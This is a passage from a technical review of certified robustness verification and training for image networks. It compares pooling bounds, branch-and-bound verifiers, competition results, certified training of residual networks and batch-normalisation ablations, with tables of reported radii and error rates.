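| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 78,416 | 0.00056 | 0.00090 | 0.00106 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |

The two papers report identical CNN-Cert results for all ten MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so the networks and images were almost certainly the same. But the Ti-Lin radii are 20 to 51% larger in the Ti-Lin paper, by Xiao, Bai and colleagues, than in the paper by Xiao, Ma and colleagues. Xiao, Ma and colleagues report that MaxLin beats Ti-Lin on every network, by up to 49%. MaxLin beats the radii in the Ti-Lin paper on only three of the ten networks, so it is unclear which method is better.

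It seems much safer to conclude that CNN-Cert's pooling bound is the loosest of the four. In the l-infinity norm, Ti-Lin's certified radii are 37 to 114% larger than CNN-Cert's and 8 to 26% larger than DeepPoly's. The Ti-Lin paper's abstract gives a gain of 253.54%, but this transposes two digits of the 235.54% in its results, and that figure is for the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. In separate tests, MaxLin's radii were 14 to 62% larger than DeepPoly's.

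These gains take almost no extra time, because each formula uses only the limits of the pooled neurons. On the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, CNN-Cert, DeepPoly and Ti-Lin all took around eight minutes per image. 3DCertify, a verifier that searches for a good upper plane, took 1.2 to 5.1 times as long as MaxLin and usually certified slightly smaller radii. The rest of the calculation is still slow. For a Tiny ImageNet network with 703,512 neurons, MaxLin took about three hours per image to certify an average radius of 0.00128.

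All the CIFAR-10 radii above are less than half of one step in an 8-bit pixel value, while certified training on CIFAR-10 aims for two or eight steps. Better pooling bounds improve the certificates for ordinary networks by a useful percentage, but the radii remain far below those targets.

### Several planes at once, and splitting into cases

Some verifiers can use several planes to bound the same maximum. CNN-Abs, the tool in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives a linear program several upper bounds on each maximum, including the plane that MaxLin adopted two years later, and uses every input as a lower bound. For the pair of inputs in [0, 4] and [1, 2], the program includes Ti-Lin's upper plane, MaxLin's upper plane and both lower planes. Together, these planes form the tightest possible convex relaxation, and the program returns the exact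 range [1, 4]. However, the verifier may have to solve two linear programs for every neuron whose limits it tries to tighten.

Even the best convex relaxation leaves a gap, which a verifier can close by splitting into cases. For two inputs, it checks the case $x_1 \ge x_2$, where the maximum is $x_1$, and the case $x_2 \ge x_1$, where the maximum is $x_2$. The maximum is linear in each case, and the property holds if it holds in both. A window of four inputs needs up to four cases, and each further window multiplies the number of combinations.

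CNN-Abs uses an existing verifier, Marabou, for the splitting and tries to give it a smaller network. It cuts the connections into a late pooling layer, treats the neurons there as inputs that can take any value within their computed bounds, and deletes everything that no longer affects the output. If Marabou proves the property for this smaller network, it also holds for the original. If Marabou finds a counterexample that does not violate the property on the original network, CNN-Abs restores some of the deleted neurons and tries again.

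The evaluation used three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, a tenth the size of those in the previous table. Each network was tested on 100 images at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, with a limit of one hour per query. For each query, the tools checked only whether a perturbation could make the second-most likely class win, which is easier than proving full robustness. CNN-Abs solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone, and its average running time was 16% shorter on those that both solved. At least one of the tools found a proof for 526 of the 900 queries and a counterexample for 49. Neither tool solved the other 325.

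### Branch and bound

Current verifiers combine splitting with fast linear bounds in a procedure called branch and bound. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, distinguish complete verifiers, which can settle any query about a ReLU network given enough computation, from incomplete ones, which may leave a robust image uncertified. Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one:

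1. Bound the margin between the correct class and a wrong one. If the lower bound is positive, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at most zero and one in which it is at least zero. The ReLU is linear in each.
3. Bound the margin in both subproblems and discard those in which it is positive.
4. Split the remaining subproblems again, until none are left, a real counterexample turns up or time runs out.

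Splitting a single neuron can make the bounds on a small residual network exact, though one split rarely helps this much in a real network. Take the two blocks $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $z = y - \text{ReLU}(y)$, with $x$ in [-1, 1]. Backward passes with lower slopes of 0 bounded $z$ by [-1, 1], twice the width of its true range, [-1, 0]. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases. If $x \le 0$, then $y = x$, the second neuron is off and $z = x$. If $x \ge 0$, then $y$ and $z$ are both 0. The bounds are now exact, without a split on the second neuron.

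Splitting also works for operations without linear pieces, but it only tightens the relaxation. For $x^2$ written as the product $x \cdot x$, the plane in the previous section gave a lower bound of -3 on [-1, 1]. After a split at zero, the two standard lower planes for products give the exact minimum of 0 in both halves. A gap remains between the planes and the curve inside each half, and no finite number of splits removes it. A verifier can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never prove one that only just holds.

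The verifier α,β-CROWN is the best-known example of this approach. The α stands for the tunable slopes of the lower lines, and the β for multipliers that add the split conditions to the linear bound. The verifier got the highest total score at VNN-COMP (2021), the field's annual competition, and won the category for residual networks on CIFAR-10.

The competition compares verifiers more fairly than most papers do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of eight teams on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers again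 ran every tool themselves. Because the competition ranks verifiers, a win in a residual category shows that a tool outperformed its rivals on those networks, but gives little evidence of how residual networks compare with plain ones.

The time needed to compute each bound limits how far the search can go. LeCates and Wu's software needed 13 seconds per instance on residual networks for CIFAR-100. At that speed, a verifier that handled 100 subproblems one by one would take more than 20 minutes. In practice, verifiers process many subproblems at once on a graphics card and reuse earlier bounds, but the number of subproblems can double with each level of splitting.

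More splitting does not always make up for a loose pooling bound. Xiao, Ma and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with max pooling on 100 images, at radii from 0.0007 to 0.0011. Without any splitting, MaxLin's certified accuracy was up to 9.1% higher than α,β-CROWN's, and it ran up to 96.5 times faster. A plausible reason is that splitting a ReLU neuron makes it exact but leaves the pooling window relaxed, unless the split also narrows the window's inputs enough that one is always the largest.

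Relating neurons to each other can also tighten the bounds without splitting. Maleki and colleagues add variables for selected products of two neurons' values and require each product to be consistent with the two neurons' squares. This avoids the limit that Salman and colleagues proved for relaxing each nonlinear layer separately. With the range of each variable held fixed, adding more products never loosens the bound. On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than linear programming and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. The verifier can save time by trying faster bounds first and using the slower ones only for wrong classes that remain unresolved, which cut the average time on a fully connected MNIST network by up to 86.3%. The formulation computes each layer from the one directly before it, so it would need to be extended to handle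 residual blocks.

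## Training runs on large residual and dense networks

Ordinary training leaves certified radii far below two or eight pixel steps, the targets in certified training. Certifying a residual network at those radii therefore requires certified training, and nobody had shown that this would work until 2018. Three papers between 2018 and 2020 showed that it does, on successively larger networks.

### The first residual network

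Wong and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with their dual-layer bounds. The small plain network has two convolutional layers, and the large one has four. The residual network has four blocks with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters. They trained each network for 60 epochs, and the radius reached its target after 20.

| Network | Hidden units | Time per epoch | Certified (clean) error, 2/255 | Certified (clean) error, 8/255 |
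|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain | 6,244 | 48 s | 52.75% (38.91%) | 79.25% (72.24%) |
| Large plain | 62,464 | 466 s | 46.59% (31.28%) | 83.43% (80.56%) |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 s | 46.11% (31.72%) | 78.22% (71.33%) |

The best earlier certified error at 2/255 was 80%, so all three networks were a large advance. The residual network took about 28 hours to train. At 2/255 it beat the large plain network by 0.48 points, or 48 of the 10,000 test images. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance in the choice of test images.

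At 8/255 the residual network's lead over the large plain network grows to 5.2 points. The small plain network comes within about one point of the residual network with a seventeenth as many hidden units. The large plain network probably trained badly, since it misclassified more clean images than the small one did. Wong and colleagues observe that the certified loss acts as a strong penalty on the weights and often drives many filters to exactly zero, so much of a large network goes unused.

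All three networks use strided convolutions instead of pooling, so the runs test residual addition but not pooling.

Wong and colleagues also train cascades of networks to make use of more capacity. The first network trains on all images, and each later one trains only on the images that its predecessors could not certify. For a new image, the cascade returns the prediction of the first network that can certify its answer. At 2/255, a cascade of residual networks lowered the robust error from 46.11% to 36.41% and raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%. Wong and colleagues present higher clean error as a downside of cascading, but at 8/255 the clean error fell slightly for all three architectures.

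The robust errors of cascades are not certified errors in the usual sense, because a perturbation can change which network's prediction the cascade returns. In a one-dimensional example with a radius of 1, the first network predicts A for inputs above 0 and B elsewhere, so it certifies A only for inputs above 1. The second network always predicts B. At 0.5 the first network certifies nothing, so the cascade returns B with a certificate from the second. But 1.2 is within the radius, and there the first network certifies A, so the cascade returns A. A valid proof for the cascade would also have to show that no earlier network certifies a different class anywhere in the input region.

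### Hybrid zonotopes

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, went on to networks with up to 4.5 million neurons. Their bounds use the hybrid zonotope domain, which lies between intervals and full tracking of the inputs. It represents the value of a neuron $v$ as

$$v = c_v + b_v\beta_v + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{v,j}\,e_j,$$

where $c_v$ is the centre and every $\beta_v$ and $e_j$ can lie anywhere in [-1, 1]. The error term $\beta_v$ belongs to this neuron alone, while the terms $e_j$ are shared by many neurons. With no shared terms, this is an ordinary interval with radius $b_v$.

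Shared error terms keep their signs, so they can cancel at a residual addition. For example, suppose the block is $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in [0.5, 0.7], written as $x = 0.6 + 0.1e$. The neuron is always on, so the branch outputs $-0.6 - 0.1e$ and the sum is exactly 0. If each path has its own error term instead, the errors add up and the result is [-0.2, 0.2], as with IBP. For $x$ in [-1, 1], the neuron is unstable and the terms cancel only partially. Enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines gives [-1, 0.5], the same range as the dual-layer method.

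The drawback is that every neuron needs $m + 2$ numbers. The first layer of Mirman and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 65,536 neurons, so tracking all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image through it would take about 200 million numbers. They therefore let the designer choose where to track dependencies by inserting "abstract layers", which change the bounds but not the network's ordinary output.

A correlation layer turns the individual errors of selected neurons into new shared terms. This does not change the set of possible values, but it lets later layers cancel these errors. A decorrelation layer deletes shared terms and adds their absolute values to each neuron's individual error, which saves memory but prevents later layers from cancelling those terms. In one configuration, the bounds start with 32 shared terms, keep eight after the first layer and four after the first residual block, and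 drop the rest after the second block.

Another abstract layer adds a loss in the middle of the network. In a deep network the intervals can grow until the numbers overflow before the final loss is computed, which leaves nothing to optimise. The intermediate loss penalises each neuron for the worst overlap between its interval and that of any neuron in the layer, including itself. The loss is therefore at least the average interval width, and minimising it narrows the intervals.

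### Results up to 4.5 million neurons

Mirman and colleagues report the following results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, choosing for each network the training scheme with the highest certified accuracy. All the networks have a correlation layer before the last linear layer, so the fourth column covers only additional correlation layers.

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Further abstract layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
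|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 18 million | Yes | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | No | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | No | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 66 million | Yes | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 25 million | No | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 0.75 million | No | 36.4% | 21.9% |

ResNet-Large clearly failed, though Mirman and colleagues stopped training it after 100 epochs because it took so long. The other five networks have certified accuracies between 19.5% and 23.2%, and the smallest network has the highest. Wong and colleagues' residual network, with 107,496 hidden units, had already reached 21.8% at this radius.

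In SkipNet-18, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, the training bounds were plain intervals all the way to the last linear layer, so the hybrid zonotopes can't explain why training succeeded on the largest networks. ResNet-34 has 16 residual blocks, and if each block doubled the interval widths, the widths would grow 65,536-fold. Training presumably kept the intervals leaving the residual branches much narrower than those entering them.

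Accuracy on SkipNet-18 depended on the training scheme. With the usual warmup, in which a box around the clean image grows to the full input region, training diverged and clean accuracy was 10.2%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Mirman and colleagues got 28.5% clean and 20.5% certified accuracy by growing the box around a random point of the input region while keeping it inside the region. Using attacked images instead of clean ones in the part of the loss not computed on the box raised certified accuracy to 21.2%. Adding abstract layers, including an intermediate loss, to the random-box scheme lowered certified accuracy to 18.5% but raised clean accuracy by one point.

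Abstract layers helped more on ResNet-Tiny. They raised certified accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points under three of the four training schemes compared and lowered it by 0.4 points under the usual warmup. These changes in accuracy are small, and the paper gives only one result for each combination. An epoch took up to twice as long with abstract layers.

The appendix also reports a plain network with only 4,852 neurons that reached 42.6% clean and 24.9% certified accuracy at the same radius, beating every network in the table on both measures. Larger networks were therefore not needed to reach this level of certified accuracy. The best plain network, with 229,576 neurons, certified 27.2%. The appendix does not give the training scheme for the plain networks, so the comparison does not prove that skip connections reduced accuracy.

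The published layer lists contain no batch normalisation, and the only pooling is average pooling in DenseNet-100. These runs therefore provide no evidence about max pooling or batch normalisation.

### The short-path hypothesis

Mirman and colleagues noticed that their deeper networks with more skip connections trained without additional abstract layers. They suggest that the skip connections let training first find a small, provable network that mostly bypasses the residual branches, and then bring in the branches where they do not worsen the bounds too much.

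This fits the block's width gain of $1 + g$, because the block hardly widens the intervals when the branch gain $g$ is close to zero. In a plain chain, a layer with almost no gain also passes on almost no signal.

Comparing SkipNet-18 and ResNet-18 nearly tests the hypothesis, because they have the same convolutional layers in their branches and main path. ResNet-18 has eight skip connections, while SkipNet-18 has them only where the resolution changes, which happens at three points according to the layer lists and four according to the paper's text. The shortest route from input to output passes through 17 weight layers in SkipNet-18 and seven in ResNet-18. ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher and its certified accuracy 1.1 points higher.

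The hypothesis is plausible but untested. The results differ in the direction it predicts, but the two runs also used different box sampling and weight penalties. The usual warmup failed on SkipNet-18, so the most informative run would have been ResNet-18 with that same warmup, which the paper does not report. The paper also does not measure how strongly the branches contribute as training proceeds.

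Mirman and colleagues also cite ResNet-Large, which they call the deepest network proved robust, measured by shortest path. However, its layer list gives a shortest path of ten layers, fewer than SkipNet-18's 17. ResNet-Large's 3.0% certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a long shortest path makes training fail.

### DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt

Xu and colleagues were the first to train several modern architectures alongside a plain network on a common schedule of 2,000 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 800 for Tiny ImageNet. They trained each network once with IBP alone and once with linear bounds during warmup. The table gives certified errors, all computed with IBP.

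| Network | CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255: linear warmup | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: linear warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 with batch normalisation | 69.56% | 66.62% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

The plain CNN-7 did best on CIFAR-10, with a certified error of 66.62%, lower than any previously published result that Xu and colleagues could find and reproduce. The choice of warmup mattered more than the architecture. Using linear bounds during warmup lowered the certified error by 2.0 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst networks differed by at most 1.6 points.

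On Tiny ImageNet the order changed, with WideResNet first and CNN-7 last. The gap between them was 3.2 points with linear warmup and 2.8 points with IBP alone. Linear warmup gained at most 1.4 points here. WideResNet also had the lowest clean error, at 72.18%, compared with 78.42% for CNN-7.

Xu and colleagues changed some networks' sizes between datasets, so their results don't show whether residual connections help more on harder datasets. They made WideResNet ten times the standard width for Tiny ImageNet, compared with four times for CIFAR-10, but kept CNN-7's convolutional layers the same. With linear bounds, one epoch on Tiny ImageNet took 635 seconds for WideResNet and 163 seconds for CNN-7. A wider CNN-7 might have done as well as WideResNet. They also doubled the depth of ResNeXt, another residual network, for Tiny ImageNet, and it beat CNN-7 by only 0.4 points.

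The largest run used ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. WideResNet reached a certified error of 91.27% at radius 1/255, with a clean error of 83.77%. It was provably right on 8.73% of the images, whereas guessing would be right on 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues had earlier reported 93.87% certified and 84.04% clean error for an IBP-trained network on this dataset. The later run changed both the training bounds and the network, so the 2.6-point improvement in certified error can't be credited to either change alone.

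### Feasibility and benefit

Certified accuracy rose more between the first and last of the three papers than it varied between architectures within either one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 21.8% for the residual network of Wong and colleagues in 2018 and 32.2% for the WideResNet of Xu and colleagues in 2020. But in the 2020 study, CNN-7 reached 33.4% without any skip connections.

Much else had changed in those two years. Wong and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and Xu and colleagues for 2,000, and the bounds, network widths, optimisers and warmup schedules also differed. Any of these differences could account for more than the one or two points that usually separate a residual network from a plain one. The runs therefore show that training these networks is feasible, but measuring a benefit from the architecture would require a plain network of similar size, tuned with equal care.

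Using the same training schedule for different networks, as Xu and colleagues do, does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a residual network may need a slower warmup than a plain one. They also report only one result for each image network, without the spread over repeated runs that they give for their main text classifiers.

### Recent work

Later gains came largely from better training losses. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) builds on one of these, CC-IBP, which blends the class margins found by an attack with the lower bounds from IBP. The loss ranges from adversarial training, when the IBP bounds have no weight, to IBP training, when they have full weight.

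De Palma adds a second network, the teacher, trained only adversarially. The certified network is trained to keep its last hidden layer close to the teacher's, even under perturbation. This significantly improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on standard image benchmarks. The teacher has the same architecture as the certified network, so the gain does not come from using a larger model. De Palma still considers the clean accuracy of certified networks far from ideal.

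Xu and colleagues trained a text transformer with one layer and a hidden size of 64, which is tiny by current standards. Two recent papers on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, use other kinds of certificate.

In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) limit how far the network can stretch the Euclidean distance between two inputs. They name large inputs and attention layers as the main obstacles, and start from ShiftViT, which replaces attention with simple shifts of features between neighbouring positions. Their method improved on earlier certified results for transformer-based architectures, but it does not address the l-infinity box used in the runs above.

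*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) keeps attention and adds random noise inside the network to obtain a probabilistic guarantee. The position of the noise matters because standard attention has no global limit on how much it can stretch distances. When the noise was added after an attention block, the network learned to compensate for it during training, so accuracy stayed the same at every noise level and the certificate was worthless. Noise added directly after the image patches were converted to vectors, before any attention, behaved as expected from the theory.

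## Controlled ablations of batch normalisation and initialisation

The large training runs changed the network, the bounds and the schedule together, so we cannot tell from them whether any one component helps. The published findings conflict most directly over batch normalisation (BN). Wong and colleagues tried BN with their dual-layer bounds and report in an appendix, giving no figures, that it may improve convergence but loosens the bound. Three years later, Shi and colleagues found that IBP training works better with BN after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last. Their controlled ablation supports this and also tests a new weight initialisation and two extra loss terms for warmup.

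### Why IBP training switches neurons off

For a given image, an inactive neuron is one whose input bounds never rise above zero, and an active neuron is one whose input bounds never fall below it. Take a neuron whose input interval has centre $c$ and radius $r$. After the ReLU, the IBP interval has width

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le -r,\\ c + r & \text{if } -r < c < r,\\ 2r & \text{if } c \ge r.\end{cases}$$

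Training on interval bounds favours narrow intervals. Lowering the centre of an unstable neuron's input interval narrows its output interval, so training tends to push the neuron down. Once the centre is below $-r$, the output is exactly 0 and no gradient from that image reaches the neuron's weights, so that image cannot push the neuron back up. Shi and colleagues observe this drift in networks without BN and find that a shorter warmup makes it worse. They argue that too many inactive neurons waste the network's capacity and block gradients.

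Linear relaxation instead creates an incentive to move a neuron's interval away from zero in either direction, because the relaxation is loosest when the interval is centred on zero.

Wong and colleagues object to BN because it moves neurons towards zero. In IBP training, this shift counteracts the downward drift but can't prevent it altogether, because the learned offset can lower the whole channel again.

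### Interval widths at initialisation

The width gain of a plain layer is $\frac{n}{2}\mathbb{E}|w|$, as derived earlier. The default initialisation in PyTorch, which Shi and colleagues call Xavier initialisation, draws weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their average absolute value is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so the gain is

$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{4}.$$

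The six hidden layers of CNN-7 have 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152 and 32,768 inputs per neuron. The gain is 1.3 for the first layer and 45 for the last, and together the six layers widen the intervals about 150,000-fold. The initialisation that Shi and colleagues propose, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, keeps the gain at 1 in every layer.

BN should cancel most of this advantage, because it removes the effect of the weights' scale. The variance formula in the paper's appendix implies that a layer with 1,152 inputs widens the intervals, relative to the spread of its values, about 19-fold under the new initialisation and about 21-fold under the default. With BN after every hidden layer, the two initialisations should therefore give almost the same starting bounds in those layers.

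Shi and colleagues measured a large difference between the default initialisation and their own early in training. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's interval width to the input's was 16.29 with the default and 11.56 with theirs. If these are natural logarithms, their initialisation made the intervals about 110 times narrower. A few epochs later the values were 11.90 and 11.24, a factor of about two in width. A plausible explanation for the smaller difference, which Shi and colleagues did not test, is that small weights change faster in relative terms. Adam at first moves each weight by roughly the learning rate of 0.0005, which is more than six times the typical weight their initialisation gives the layer with 32,768 inputs.

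Shi and colleagues propose halving weights in residual networks, but BN would cancel this adjustment too if it came directly after the halved layer. The ablation on CNN-7 does not test the adjustment because CNN-7 has no residual connections.

### The warmup regularisers

One of the extra loss terms penalises wide intervals. Let $\Delta_0$ be the average interval width at the input and $\Delta_i$ the average at hidden layer $i$, before the ReLU. With $m$ hidden layers and a tolerance τ, the term is

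$$\frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big(0,\; \tau - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big).$$

Shi and colleagues set τ to 0.5, so a layer incurs a penalty only when its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's.

The other term discourages an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. It takes the ratio of the two groups' total distances from zero, measured at the interval centres, and the ratio of their contributions to the layer's variance, and adds a penalty when either ratio is outside the range from ½ to 2. The groups can still differ in size. For example, a layer with 30 active neurons centred at 2 and 60 inactive ones centred at -1 has ratios of 1 and 2, so it incurs no penalty.

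The weight of both terms falls linearly to zero as the radius grows, so the last phase of training uses only the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10, the regularisers lengthen a 160-epoch run by about 9%.

### The ablation on CNN-7

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, five times for each setting. The radius rises over 20 epochs in the 70-epoch schedule and over 80 epochs in the 160-epoch schedule. They computed all certified errors with IBP, and the standard deviations of these errors over the five runs range from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

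| Setting | Certified error, 70 epochs | Certified error, 160 epochs | Clean error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BN | 70.18% | 69.43% | 57.08% |
| BN after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% | 57.21% |
| BN throughout | 69.88% | 67.01% | 53.80% |
| BN throughout, new initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% | 54.59% |
| The same, with width term | 68.96% | 66.74% | 53.08% |
| The same, with balance term instead | 69.38% | 66.46% | 53.29% |
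| BN throughout, both terms, default initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% | 52.45% |
| All changes | 68.81% | 65.58% | 51.72% |

Adding BN after the convolutions made no clear difference when training for 160 epochs and raised certified error by 0.9 points when training for 70. Adding another BN layer after the hidden fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs, then lowered certified error by 2.2 points when training for 160 epochs. The CNN-7 of Xu and colleagues had no BN after this layer. The ablation doesn't test BN after this layer alone, so it can't show whether the convolutional layers need BN.

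The new initialisation raised certified error by 0.6 points over 160 epochs without the regularisers, but lowered it by 0.8 points with both. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller output variance harms the early epochs, when the radius is small and training is close to ordinary training. They also tried Kaiming initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, which has a larger width gain than the default. Certified error was 68.07% with Kaiming initialisation, 67.01% with the default and 67.63% with the initialisation with gain 1, so a lower initial gain did not consistently lead to a better network.

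Varying the starting value of the regularisers' weight from 0.1 to 2 gave certified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%. This range of 1.5 points is about as large as the 1.4 points that the initialisation and regularisers together gained over BN alone. Shi and colleagues say their method is not very sensitive to this value, which holds for settings of 0.5 and 1.

A further experiment separates BN's two operations, using the same network and the 160-epoch schedule.

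| Subtracts the mean | Divides by the standard deviation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.91% |
| Yes | No | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.07% |
| No | Yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.78% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.58% |

The last row has the same errors as the complete method, so all four settings presumably include the new initialisation and the regularisers. If so, these changes gave no benefit without BN, since plain IBP training without BN had a certified error of 69.43%. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect this, noting that a network without BN can reduce the width penalty simply by making all its values smaller.

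Centring and scaling in batch normalisation both raise the share of active neurons. Scaling divides by a positive number, which cannot itself make an inactive neuron active, so its effect must come from changes in training. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling makes optimisation easier, so that training relies less on switching neurons off to reduce the loss.

It is less certain whether balance itself improves accuracy. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the newer methods TAPS and MTL-IBP activated fewer neurons than IBP on clean MNIST images at radius 0.1, but had higher clean and certified accuracy. Even ordinary training on CIFAR-10 left about 64% of neurons off for a given image. A neuron that is inactive for one image may be useful for another, so the 90.6% in the table is not the share of neurons that are dead.

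### How both findings can hold

Wong and colleagues comment on the tightness of the bounds, while Shi and colleagues measure certified error after training. BN can loosen the bounds for the current weights and still help training reach better weights. Boopathy and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks, and their results are consistent with BN loosening the bounds, but the weights in those networks had not adapted to the bounds.

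Few neurons are unstable after certified training, even with BN's centring. The unstable share, which is 100% minus the active and inactive shares in the table, is 2.8% with full BN and 2.1% without it. BN centres a channel's values across many images, so the interval for a single image can still lie well away from zero. If the values followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an unstable share of 2.8% would correspond to an interval radius of about 0.035.

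Training length may also have contributed to the disagreement. BN throughout lowered certified error by 2.4 points with 160 epochs of training but by only 0.3 points with 70. Wong and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, though with a different optimiser and different bounds.

The type of relaxation is probably only part of the explanation, because BN also helped CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds during warmup. Shi and colleagues report that BN lowered CROWN-IBP's certified error from 68.02% to 66.93% without loss fusion, and from 76.11% to 68.8% with it. Their initialisation and regularisers made no significant further difference to CROWN-IBP. They point out that linear relaxation is also tight for active neurons, and that CROWN-IBP left about 19% of neurons active even without the regularisers.

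CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from IBP and ends with pure IBP training, whereas the method of Wong and colleagues uses linear relaxation throughout. Neither paper gives certified errors with and without BN for networks trained entirely on dual-layer bounds, the comparison that would directly test the claim of Wong and colleagues.

### Faults in batch normalisation code

Results with BN also depend on details of the code that papers rarely describe. Mao and colleagues examined published implementations of certified training and found two faults.

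One fault in the code concerns gradient accumulation, which handles batches too large for memory by splitting them into parts and summing the parts' gradients before updating the weights. The faulty code computed the BN statistics separately for each part. If a batch of 128 images is split into four, the code normalises each part with statistics from only 32 images, so accumulation no longer reproduces training on the full batch. Mao and colleagues instead compute the statistics over the full batch and use them for every part. This adds little computation, because a forward pass requires much less than a full certified training step.

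The other fault affects methods that combine several losses. The code typically used running averages of the mean and variance for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's statistics for the clean loss. The two losses were therefore computed on different functions, even though the network parameters were the same. This prevented researchers from training on a weighted sum of the losses, and earlier work put all the weight on the robust loss. Mao and colleagues set the statistics once per batch, from the clean images, and use them for the attack and every loss. They found that giving the clean loss some weight can then greatly improve both clean and certified accuracy at small radii.

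The running averages in batch normalisation lag behind the network's current weights, so Mao and colleagues also recompute the mean and variance for the finished network and use those at test time.

It's hard to tell how much these corrections improve accuracy. For IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.1%. The new code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.8% after further tuning. In this case tuning mattered far more than the code. However, the published figure was the best of three runs, and the mismatch between attack and clean loss could not have affected IBP, which trains without an attack.

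Differences were larger on CNN-5, a smaller network, where Mao and colleagues ran their own code and an earlier implementation with the same settings. Certified accuracy with their code and the earlier implementation, respectively, was 92.88% and 81.81% for IBP, 92.62% and 90.87% for SABR, and 92.49% and 91.45% for MTL-IBP. The two programs differ in more than BN, and the settings came from the benchmark's own tuning for CNN-7, which may favour its code. The gap is largest for IBP, the only one of the three methods that doesn't use an attack, so inconsistent statistics between attack and loss cannot explain it. Mao and colleagues say the effects cannot be fully separated, because correcting BN makes new settings available for tuning.

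### Later evidence

Later studies have mostly adopted these changes without testing BN again. Mao and colleagues treat BN as built into their library. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) keep Shi and colleagues' CNN-7 as their main network but search over many training settings, including the weight of the regularisers. For CROWN-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, a lower regulariser weight than in earlier work gave strictly better combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Plain IBP also gave better combinations with a longer warmup and more weight on the clean loss than earlier studies used. The initialisation and regularisers make a short warmup workable, but a longer one can still be better.

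*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses a simpler penalty based on interval width, called ForwAbs. It replaces every network weight with its absolute value, removes the ReLUs and passes the input widths through the resulting network once. The penalty overestimates the IBP widths, since a ReLU can only narrow an interval, but it requires about half the computation of IBP. With a suitably tuned coefficient, it reduced the IBP loss to roughly the same level as MTL-IBP. This supports the idea that penalising widths tightens interval bounds, but does not show that it improves certified accuracy.

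None of these studies compares BN with other normalisation layers. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes its mean and variance from a single input, so the result does not depend on other images in the batch. But perturbing the input then changes these statistics, so the bounds must account for division by an uncertain number even at test time. Xu and colleagues avoided this division by removing the variance from layer normalisation in their text transformer, but their experiment does not isolate the effect on certified accuracy. Mirman and colleagues trained residual networks without BN, which shows that it is not strictly necessary, but they did not train matching networks with it.

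### From CNN-7 to deep residual networks

In a residual block, BN usually rescales the branch but not the skip connection. This can make widths grow over many blocks, an effect that CNN-7 cannot reproduce. The ablation also cannot show whether BN should come before or after the addition.

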